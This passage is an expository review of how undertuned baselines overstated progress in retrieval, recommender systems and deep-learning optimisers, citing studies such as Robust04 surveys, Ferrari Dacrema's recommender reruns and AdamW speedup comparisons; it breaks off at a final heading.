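To find out how common the problem was, Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, surveyed 109 papers that reported scores on Robust04. In 36 of them, the baseline scored below 0.258, the median of the original TREC runs that used short queries. In 65, even the best new result scored below untuned RM3. Only six papers beat the best original TREC run, which scored 0.333, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Of the 18 papers with neural methods, 12 had a best result below untuned RM3. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or other goals, so a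 low score was not always a failure.

To test additivity directly, the team then took five neural models from the public toolkit MatchZoo, trained them on Robust04's relevance judgements and used them to rerank the documents retrieved by a tuned BM25 with RM3. Each document's final score was a weighted average of its neural and RM3 scores, with the weight chosen on separate validation queries.

| Method | AP with Paper 1's splits | AP with Paper 2's splits |
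|---|---|---|
| Tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.2987 | 0.3033 |
| + DSSM | 0.2993 | 0.3026 |
| + CDSSM | 0.2988 | 0.2995 |
| + KNRM | 0.3033 | 0.3036 |
| + DUET | 0.3021 | 0.3051 |
| + DRMM | 0.3126 | 0.3152 |

Only DRMM's gain over the tuned baseline was statistically significant. It raised AP by 0.012 or 0.014, about half the 0.024 gain in its original paper (from 0.255 to 0.279). The other four models added almost nothing.

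This test could have been unfair to the neural models. The team used MatchZoo's implementations and trained each model for at most five passes through the data. They also had only a few hundred queries, and models that try to learn the meaning of words may need many more. But the result does not seem to depend on one toolkit. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reports that a later study reached the same finding with more models and completely different implementations.

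### Gains that survived tuned baselines

By then, Google had released a better kind of neural model, BERT, in October 2018. BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It was pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, so it had learned a lot about language before anyone trained it to rank documents. In January 2019, Nogueira and Cho applied it to MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages and real search queries. A system's score there is the reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage in its top ten, averaged over queries. BERT raised the best test score from 0.281 to 0.359 in less than a week, while the BM25 baseline scored 0.165.

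BERT also succeeded on Robust04, where it outperformed the baseline that the earlier models had failed to beat. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) used the same splits and raised AP from 0.3033 to 0.3278, with *p* < 10⁻⁷. Later that year, *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval* (Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues) reached 0.3697, just above the record from 2009. Its system scored every sentence in a document separately and combined the best few scores with the document's RM3 score.

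Their own baseline used default settings and scored 0.2903, so the reported gain was 0.079. Against the tuned baseline of 0.3033, the gain would be 0.066, which is about a sixth smaller but still about five times DRMM's gain.

Picking the luckiest of the 15 versions the team tried can't explain the result. The three versions with the best training recipe scored between 0.3676 and 0.3697, and the top version also raised AP on two newer news collections, from 0.282 to 0.332 and from 0.314 to 0.350. The team trained BERT to judge relevance using web passages and tweets. On Robust04, they fitted only the few weights that combined the scores, which left much less room for overfitting.

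*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports that at least two other teams reproduced the MS MARCO result within weeks. In TREC's 2019 evaluation, BERT-based systems from different teams also scored substantially higher as a group than earlier neural models.

In these comparisons, BERT had learned from text and relevance judgements that BM25 and RM3 can't use. It also took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as BM25 to answer a query, according to figures that Keyaki (2022) reproduces in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* ("Neural networks in the information retrieval community"). The gain was real, but AP does not measure the extra time it required.

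Lin withdrew his scepticism in December 2019 in *The neural hype, justified!*, subtitled "a recantation". He accepted that BERT and related models had greatly improved retrieval. The evidence about the earlier models still stood, and the survey he co-wrote in 2020 repeats it. Both generations of models had reported gains over weaker baselines, and tuned baselines had made it possible to tell them apart.

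### BM25 as a baseline for search agents

*Latent Terms* (2026) notes that retrieval researchers commonly tune BM25 to each dataset. Work on AI agents has not always done so. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark for agents that search a document collection repeatedly before answering a question. Every language model tested was more accurate with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever, than with BM25.

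Two papers suggest that the BM25 baseline was poorly configured. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that BM25 did worst on the benchmark's full documents when it used the settings from earlier work. When the documents were split into passages, BM25 beat the neural retrievers in most cases, and one agent using it reached 57.2% accuracy, the highest in the study. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) attributes the low scores of earlier BM25 baselines mainly to badly chosen parameters and retrieving too few documents. It concludes that a well-configured BM25 can be enough for capable agents on this benchmark, but does not claim that this holds everywhere.

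The neural retrievers were also at a disadvantage, because agents tend to write queries in the style of a web search, whereas many neural retrievers were trained on questions in full sentences. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* reports that translating the agents' queries into such questions significantly improved neural retrieval, an improvement that a team tuning only BM25 would have missed.

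Other results show that BM25 can be a strong baseline for agents, but they don't isolate the effect of tuning. In *SAGE* (2026), an agent that usually searched only once per question did markedly better with BM25 than with neural retrievers on short-answer questions, though one neural retriever came close on open-ended ones. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares agents that explore a collection as raw files with agents that can search it using BM25. On 150 questions over the full collection, the BM25 agent scored 69.4, 32.5 points more than the file-reading agent with the same model and limit of 80 calls. BM25 without an agent also beat the file-reading agent, scoring 54.8. On the smallest version of the collection, plain BM25 and the file-reading agent were statistically tied, so testing only at that size would not have revealed the difference.

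## What happened in recommender systems when baselines were tuned?

In information retrieval, critics mostly compared tuned baselines with other teams' published scores. Critics of recommender systems research often also reran the new methods' code, which uncovered faults besides poor tuning.

A recommender system suggests films, products or songs based on what people have already watched, bought or played. In top-n recommendation, it gives each user a list of *n* items. To test the system, researchers hide some of each user's past choices, train it on the rest and check whether the hidden items appear in the list. Recall at 20 is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20, and precision is the share of listed items that were hidden. When each user has only one hidden item, researchers report the hit rate, which is the share of users whose list contains it. Another measure,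 NDCG, gives more credit for hidden items nearer the top.

Nearest-neighbour methods date from the 1990s. The item-based version, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen, and counts two items as similar if the same people chose both. If the data record only whether someone chose an item, the formula that Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) use in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* becomes

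similarity = *c* / (√(*n*₁*n*₂) + *h*),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ people chose each item and *c* people chose both. Suppose two films have 100 viewers each and share 50, while two others have 2 viewers each and share 1. With *h* = 0, both pairs have a similarity of 0.5, although the second figure depends on a single person. With *h* = 10, the similarities are 0.45 and 0.08. The number of similar items to consult is another setting, so even this simple method needs tuning.

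Matrix factorisation learns a list of numbers for each user and each item. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The length of the lists, called the embedding size, is one of its main settings.

### Rerunning the neural recommenders

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed deep-learning methods for top-n recommendation. With reasonable effort, they could reproduce only 7, because the others lacked working code or usable public data. They reran each of the 7 on its original data, generally with the published settings. They gave 35 tuning trials to each of the simple baselines, which were nearest-neighbour methods and two methods that follow random walks between users and items (P³α and RP³β). They also tested recommending the same list of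 most popular items to every user.

The table gives one result for each neural method.

| Neural method | Data and measure | Neural method's score | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate at 5 | 0.6872 | 0.7018 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision at 10 | 0.3077 | 0.3327 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.0772 | 0.1837 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.0543 | 0.2135 |
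| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate at 5 | 0.7024 | 0.7105 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | 0.1843 | 0.2910 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall at 20 | 0.2626 | 0.2196 |

Simple baselines often beat the first six methods, but CVAE and CDL did better on some datasets when the recommendation lists had 100 items or more. NeuMF beat the simple baselines on MovieLens 1M, with a hit rate of 0.5486 against 0.4922, but SLIM, a linear model from 2011, scored 0.5589 when tuned.

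Mult-VAE beat every simple baseline by 10–20%. Whether it beat SLIM depended on the measure. On the Netflix data, Mult-VAE had higher recall at 100 (0.5476 against 0.5289), but SLIM had slightly higher NDCG at 20 (0.2473 against 0.2448).

Some of the original baselines had clearly received little tuning. The NeuMF paper varied only the number of neighbours in ItemKNN, and the CMN paper used a version without the correction *h*. But other faults also favoured the new methods. The code for NeuMF and MCRec used test results to choose how long to train. SpectralCF beat the best baseline by 50% on the data split supplied with it, in which the test set contained far more popular items than random sampling would produce. On a new random split, it did slightly worse than a list of the most popular items, even after Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had retuned it. They asked its authors about the original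 split but received no explanation.

The reruns mostly did new tuning only for the baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues considered this fair because the original teams had chosen their settings for the same data. The test also somewhat favored the baselines, because a neural method lost if any one of several baselines beat it. That could matter on Pinterest, where the margins were only 1–2%, but it can't explain CDL's result, because the best baseline found almost four times as many hidden items as CDL did.

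In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) extended the earlier work. They found 26 relevant papers, reproduced the set-up of 12, and raised the number of tuning trials to 50. Nearest-neighbour and random-walk methods outperformed 8 of the 12 neural methods. Adding linear models and matrix factorisation to the baselines raised the number of neural methods outperformed to 11. The exception was again Mult-VAE, which clearly beat all the baselines on only one dataset.

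One of the added baselines, a linear model called EASE, appeared in 2019, after all 12 papers. A neural method that loses to EASE is therefore not the best choice now, but EASE was not available for comparison when the method was published.

Long training times partly explain why researchers neglected to tune baselines. According to *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, one training run on MovieLens 1M took four hours for NeuMF, four minutes for SLIM and about 12 seconds for EASE. At those speeds, 50 trials would take more than eight days for NeuMF and ten minutes for EASE. A team that compares its method with several neural baselines therefore has a strong reason to copy old settings. But training time doesn't explain the neglect of simple baselines, which were quick to tune. The paper suggests confirmation bias as another cause, as Lin did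 for retrieval.

### How long a good baseline takes

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied the related task of predicting the rating a user will give a film, measured by root mean square error, where lower is better. Five years of papers had reported steady progress over matrix factorisation on the MovieLens 10M dataset. Rendle and colleagues reran both ordinary matrix factorisation and a Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of parameter values instead of using one.

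| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when Rendle and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix factorisation | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best newer method | 0.7634 | not rerun |

The two earlier figures for ordinary matrix factorisation came from different papers but essentially the same method. They differ by 0.023, more than the 0.018 that new methods reportedly gained between 2013 and 2017.

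The Bayesian version beat all eleven newer methods, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.0001, effectively a tie. The ordinary version beat four of the eleven. Rendle and colleagues then added techniques about ten years old, which use the date of each rating and which films each user had watched. This reduced the error to 0.7485, well below that of any newer method. Part of this gain came from giving the model a list of the films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Without that information, the results were slightly worse.

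This took very few tuning trials. For ordinary matrix factorisation, the team tried eight combinations of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty that limits overfitting), then increased the embedding size to 512. But they based the ranges on settings that had worked in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Rendle had written the software they used, and Koren had been on the winning team. Few researchers could have brought so much expertise to these baselines, and counting trials would leave out nearly all of it.

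The Netflix Prize shows how long it can take to learn to run a method well. Netflix offered the prize for reducing its own system's error by 10%, and the contest lasted about three years. Contestants recognised matrix factorisation as promising from the start, but kept finding better ways to run it. On the leaderboard data, the error of the plain method fell by about 0.011, from 0.9094 in an early paper to 0.8985 in a later one. That is about as much as the best overall entry, which could combine any number of methods, improved in the year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes (just under 0.010).

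Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to incentives. Netflix rewarded contestants for low error regardless of method, so they kept improving old methods. A researcher who gets a better score from an old method on MovieLens 10M will struggle to publish the result.

Rendle and colleagues also argue that the usual signs of a reliable experiment do not reveal this problem. Significance tests measure the variation within one set-up, as the example of SGD and Adam showed. One earlier paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, but Rendle and colleagues reduced the method's error by 0.056. Reproducibility doesn't help either, because rerunning a badly configured baseline gives the same bad score. Even a search over settings can fail if its ranges are too narrow or if it leaves out steps that experts take for granted, such as centring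 or shuffling the data.

Rendle and colleagues did not retune the newer methods, and they accept that these might also improve with more careful tuning. Their results therefore show that the old ranking was wrong but don't establish a new one.

### Making any model the winner

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, deliberately created unequal tuning. They ran each of seven deep-learning recommenders on three datasets, once untuned and once tuned. The untuned runs used values picked arbitrarily by hand from each setting's range, and the tuned runs used an automatic search of 10 to 50 trials. The table shows NDCG at 10 on MovieLens 1M.

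| Model | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mult-DAE | 0.071 | 0.300 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.006 | 0.294 |
| GMF | 0.016 | 0.280 |
| NeuMF | 0.021 | 0.277 |
| ONCF | 0.037 | 0.225 |
| ConvMF | 0.022 | 0.160 |
| NGCF | 0.013 | 0.100 |

On all three datasets, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one, so Shehzad and Jannach could have presented any of the seven models as the winner by tuning only that model. For example, NGCF is the worst of the seven when all are tuned, and Mult-DAE scores three times as high. But a paper that tuned only NGCF could report a score of 0.100 against 0.071 for Mult-DAE, its best untuned rival, which is a 41% improvement.

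This experiment is close to a worst case. Recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.162, higher than every untuned model and higher than tuned NGCF. Settings copied from an earlier paper would often do better than arbitrary ones, so the experiment shows how large the distortion can be but not how often it happens.

EASE was much less sensitive to tuning. It has only one setting that matters, and with an arbitrary value it still ranked around the middle of the tuned neural models. With tuning, it came first on every dataset, scoring 0.343 on MovieLens 1M.

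Shehzad and Jannach also examined what 21 papers from five conferences in 2022 reported about tuning. Only two gave the search ranges, the search procedure and the best settings for every model and dataset. Six gave no information about how the baselines were tuned. Ten linked to working code repositories, but none of those repositories included code for the baselines or for tuning. Shehzad and Jannach stress that poor documentation does not prove poor tuning and acknowledge similar gaps in their own earlier papers.

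### Has the practice changed?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same problems in newer kinds of recommender. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, reran four methods from the SIGIR conferences of 2023 and 2024 that use diffusion, a technique from image generation in which a model learns to remove noise step by step. For every paper, at least one tuned baseline matched or beat the new method. On a dataset of Amazon book purchases, ItemKNN had a recall at 10 of 0.1133, while the best version of the diffusion model DiffRec had 0.0835. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) extended the study to nine methods and could fully reproduce only 25% of the reported results. Well-tuned simpler baselines consistently beat even the scores in the original papers.

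Both studies relied on limited tuning of the diffusion models. Benigni and colleagues used the original settings for DiffRec and acknowledge that a wider search might improve it. They also note that a weak baseline can leave the new method undertuned, since a team whose model already beats the baseline has little reason to keep improving it. The published settings may then be poor for both methods.

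*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examines models that try to infer why a user is browsing. One of them, DGCF, had a reported recall at 20 of 0.179 on the Gowalla dataset, but its authors' code and settings gave only 0.133. Settings found by another team raised this to 0.173. RP³β, a simple baseline that needs far less computation, scored 0.183. Simple baselines also beat the other four models that the study could run.

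Several of the intent-aware papers had given every model the same embedding size, in one case "for a fair comparison". A shared size is unfair if the models work best at different sizes. Benigni and colleagues cite later work by Rendle's team in which a 2008 matrix factorisation method, iALS, became very competitive with an embedding size in the thousands, whereas many papers use 64 or 128. Even critics can miss such settings. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) gave each model 20 to 50 trials and found iALS mediocre, but noted that less common ranges for its settings might improve it.

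Researchers share more code than they used to. Benigni and colleagues mention a study of graph-based recommenders in which 90% of papers shared code for the new model. But Shehzad and colleagues could run the code from only 5 of 13 papers on intent-aware recommenders, about the same proportion as in 2019, and none of the five shared code for its baselines. Shared code can also reveal other errors. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025), for example, reports faulty data splits and leaks of test data. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of reproducibility papers, concludes that this work has improved transparency but still relies on a narrow range of datasets and algorithms. Newer projects offer common testing frameworks, such as *RecRankerEval* (2025) for recommenders based on language models and *Eval4DiRec* (2026)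 for those based on diffusion models.

On this evidence, access to code has improved more than the tuning of baselines. But the intent-aware and diffusion papers date from 2020 to 2024, so they can't show what researchers do now. Jannach or Ferrari Dacrema also co-wrote most of the critical studies, although Rendle's team independently reached a similar conclusion.

These studies include few responses from the authors they criticise. For the extended study of 2021, the team sent 14 requests to authors whose work it could not reproduce, and 10 went unanswered. NeuRec's creators did help, but nobody could explain why the method's results differed from the published ones. Hidasi, who created a neural recommender called GRU4Rec, raised the problem that faulty reimplementations can make new methods look worse than they are. An early critical study had found that the first version of GRU4Rec did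 not beat a nearest-neighbour method. Benigni and colleagues report that Hidasi and Czapp later examined six versions of GRU4Rec written by other people and found that many lacked features of the original, which could lower the scores dramatically. Anyone who used those versions as baselines would have underestimated GRU4Rec.

Some complex models do beat tuned baselines. Shehzad and colleagues cite a study by Anelli and others in which graph-based models outperformed extensively tuned traditional methods, though Benigni and colleagues add that this happened only on some datasets. *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models beat conventional recommenders by up to 170% in NDCG at 10 when predicting a user's next choice, but were too slow for real-time use. Tuning alone raised Mult-DAE's score by more than 300% in Shehzad and Jannach's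 experiment, so a gain of that size is not decisive unless both sides were tuned equally carefully.

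## What happened in deep learning when baselines were tuned?

The simple recommenders in the studies above took little time to tune. But in deep learning, the baseline is often a neural network as large as the new one, and tuning it properly can take hundreds of training runs.

### Recurrent networks, image generators and metric learning

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The usual baseline was the LSTM, a design from 1997. Papers had reported better results for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automatic search. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave all three the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the strength of regularisation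 and a few other settings. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

The scores below are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. All the networks have 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
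| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points, NAS by 4.3 and the RHN by 3.2, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained least because its designers had already tuned it more extensively, something they consider nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They estimate a gap of 1.0 is larger than noise. Another team working at the same time got an LSTM down to 57.3, so the result does not depend on one team's tuning.

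Reusing settings from another dataset could have hidden the LSTM's advantage on WikiText-2. With the settings that worked best on Penn Treebank, the LSTM scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, about level with the RHN's 75.6. Tuning it on WikiText-2 put it almost ten points ahead. On a third dataset, which tests prediction one character at a time, the retuned LSTM and RHN tied. Neither matched the RHN's published score on that dataset, probably because Melis's team trained for only about a tenth as long.

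The second case concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants in *Are GANs Created Equal?*. They used the same architecture for nearly all seven, tried 100 random combinations of settings per variant on each dataset, and retrained the best combination 50 times with new random seeds. They scored the variants by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The table shows results for four of the seven.

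| Variant | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

No GAN variant was best on every dataset. WGAN-GP beat the original 2014 GAN by 25 points on faces but lost to it by more than 13 on digits. Results also depended on the tuning budget. A weaker variant with many trials could beat a stronger one with few, which is consistent with curves of expected validation performance that cross.

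Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed the 2014 model. Their scores support a slightly weaker conclusion, because WGAN's average was better on all four datasets, though only by 0.1 on digits. WGAN was also more sensitive to its settings. When the team narrowed the search ranges using results from the clothing dataset, the new ranges also worked well for the 2014 model on other datasets, but less reliably for WGAN. The claims of general superiority were therefore mostly unsupported, though some large gains on particular datasets remained.

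Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that searching with a photograph of a car finds others of the same model. Researchers had proposed many loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, and often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned thirteen losses, plus a version of one of them that selects difficult examples. Each got 50 rounds of automatic search with four-fold cross-validation, and ten final training runs.

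On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest neighbour 68.1% of the time, more often than any other loss tested. The best newer losses beat it by 85.5% to 81.8% on cars and by 76.2% to 73.1% on products. These are relative gains of under 5%, whereas many papers had claimed gains of over 100%. The two losses that led on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

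Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only *N*/2 pairs from a batch of *N* images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. The code also set a threshold in another classic method, the triplet loss, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers quoted these scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

The comparisons had other flaws besides unequal tuning. Some papers gave the new method a better network than its rivals had, and most picked their best result using the test set. Musgrave's team fixed these flaws, but the settings they used for all methods did not suit every one. FastAP, one of the losses, performed poorly with batches of 32 images but caught up with the rest in a supplementary test with batches of 256.

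### Why a more general optimiser should not lose

The debate about optimisers is still active. In the SGD and Adam example above, a difference disappeared once researchers tuned Adam's ε setting. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) had explained why this should happen in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, starting from the fact that some optimisers contain others as special cases.

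An optimiser's update rule takes the training history *H* and a choice of settings, and returns the next weights. Rule *N* contains rule *M* if, for every choice of settings φ for *M*, there is a sequence of settings ψ₁, ψ₂, … for *N* such that

lim *N*(*H*, ψᵢ) = *M*(*H*, φ) as *i* → ∞.

In other words, *N* can approximate *M* arbitrarily closely. For example, SGD with momentum adds a multiple γ of the previous step to each new one, so setting γ = 0 gives plain SGD.

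Adam can approximate momentum at the very large values of ε described earlier. Suppose two weights have typical gradients of 0.001 and 0.1. With ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, Adam divides the first gradient by about 0.001 and the second by about 0.1, so both weights move by similar amounts. With ε = 10, it divides them by 10.001 and 10.1. These divisors are almost equal, so the steps are nearly proportional to the gradients, as they are with momentum. The learning rate has to rise to compensate for the larger divisor, so a search that varies ε alone may miss the good settings.

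If method *N* contains method *M* as a special case, *N*'s best possible result is at least as good as *M*'s, because *N* can be set to reproduce *M*'s best run. A report that *N* did worse therefore suggests that *N* was not fully tuned. If *N* did better, its advantage may be real, or *M* may be undertuned. This argument ignores the effort of tuning, which usually grows with the number of settings. Even a fully tuned *N* can also do slightly worse than *M* on data it wasn't tuned on, because of selection noise.

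Choi and colleagues tested whether the settings that let Adam match momentum are too hard to find, using image and language tasks with 10, 50 or 100 trials per optimiser. The more general optimiser never did worse than its special cases, within the margin of error. They also reproduced earlier results that seemed to contradict the argument. For an image classifier, SGD's lead over Adam disappeared when they tuned momentum and ε as well as the learning rate. Cooper and colleagues later saw the lead disappear too. For a language model trained on *War and Peace*, fuller tuning reversed the order, so that Adam beat momentum and momentum beat plain SGD.

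The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, and one was 9,475, so a search near the default would have missed some of them. Choi's team chose its own search ranges through preliminary experiments, and it acknowledges that the effort behind such choices is hard to quantify.

Some optimisers still had a clear advantage after tuning. On one transformer language model, Adam reached the target error in 60% as many steps as momentum. When neither optimiser was a special case of the other, as with Adam and RMSProp, the argument gave no reason to expect either to do better, and neither did so consistently in the experiments.

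### Claimed speedups over AdamW

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training large language models. Developers of many newer optimisers claim that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much data or computation to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these optimisers against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defines speedup as the amount of training text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser needs.

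The baseline in many earlier papers used a recipe from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser no better than tuned AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speedup over the baseline.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser the same way. They started near the settings in each optimiser's original paper, varied one setting at a time, and kept any change that reduced the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. They then fitted curves to these results to predict good settings for the largest model.

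| Optimiser | Claimed speedup | Speedup after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | not significant below 500 million parameters |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 up to 520 million parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3 up to 520 million parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

SOAP's claim held up best, and its paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. Even a careful search can therefore produce a weak baseline if another part of the experiment is faulty.

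Using the same settings for every optimiser did not make comparisons fair either. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. In one test, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS.

Muon, SOAP and similar optimisers still had a real advantage. They transform a whole matrix of gradients at once instead of rescaling each number separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, though, their lower loss no longer improved performance on other benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%.

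Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the advantage does not have to shrink as models grow. They derived rules for scaling the learning rate with network size, and reduced weight decay in proportion to the network's width. Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, then stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared.

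Small errors in settings matter here because loss falls so slowly with computation. If loss *L* is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is the amount of computation, then for small changes

d*C*/*C* = −(1/α) · d*L*/*L*.

Estimates of α for language models are as low as 0.05, which makes 1/α 20. A 2% difference in loss then looks like a 40% difference in computation, so a slightly wrong learning rate could create or hide a speedup of about 1.4 times.

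This could explain part of the disagreement. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen's team checked its predicted settings with a full search for AdamW only. If the predictions were less accurate for Muon, the newer method, the comparison was unfair to it. But the two teams also used different training data, and Qiu and colleagues suggest poorly chosen settings only as a hypothesis for the conflicting results. Neither team's results support a general twofold speedup.

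### Muon with equal data and equal time

Muon's measured advantage also depends on which resource the comparison holds equal. At each step, Muon takes a running average of the gradients for a weight matrix and makes it approximately orthogonal, so that the update has a similar size in every direction. This takes extra computation. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and an image classifier. They trained the classifier on two versions of a dataset, one with the same number of images in every class and one with about a hundred times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest.

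The team tried 23 configurations of each optimiser on each task, then trained the best configuration of each from five matched random starting points. They fixed every choice before looking at the test data.

| Task | Muon's test loss, equal data | Muon's average validation loss, equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | 4.8% lower | 7.0% higher |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | 7.0% lower | 3.4% higher |
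| Images, balanced classes | 11.5% lower | 19.7% lower |
| Images, unbalanced classes | 26.0% lower | 22.3% lower |

With equal data, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired test comparisons. With equal training time, it kept its lead on images but fell behind on language. The optimiser's calculations took 56–70% of training time with Muon and 6–9% with AdamW, so Muon processed less than half as much data per second. On images, its gain per example was large enough to make up for the slower processing.

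The equal-time result on language is less certain. For the larger language model, the gap in loss at the end of the time limit was 0.7%, and its confidence interval included zero. The team also chose both optimisers' configurations for their performance with equal data, so neither was tuned for equal time. Muon's overhead depends on the software and the size of the model, and Akhtar and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model on which it was much smaller. Their result therefore does not show that AdamW is faster for large language models.

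A small tuning budget also hurt Muon more than AdamW. With one candidate drawn at random from the 23, Muon's average validation loss was 13.7% worse than with its best candidate, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten candidates, the average losses were 0.7% and 0.1% worse, respectively. Limiting both optimisers to the same one or two tries would therefore have hurt Muon more.

### Good scores can come before a stable ranking

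In a much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested how many trials a comparison needs. They trained 162,864 policies using ten algorithms that learn to control a robot or play a game from recorded behaviour alone. The study covered 114 datasets, usually with about 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset.

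In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint, most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, probably because the strongest algorithms often had similar scores, so small late improvements could still change their order. In Atari games, where a player chooses from a short list of actions, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, but the best scores kept rising.

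Omi and colleagues measured stability by how closely rankings from smaller searches matched the ranking from the full search. The match must become perfect by the end even if the final ranking is wrong, so the study shows how quickly rankings from smaller searches approach the final one, but not how many trials are needed to find the true order.

Tuning changed how some algorithms ranked. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ when both used published settings, but above it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, a baseline that copies the recorded actions, had often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked around the middle in continuous control, and a version that copies only the better recordings came first on Atari. ACT, a more elaborate method, came first in continuous control.

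Repeating runs with new random seeds would not have replaced this search, because scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset that the team checked. The winner also depended on which datasets were used. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about a quarter of random selections of ten continuous-control datasets.

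### Language models scored below their ability

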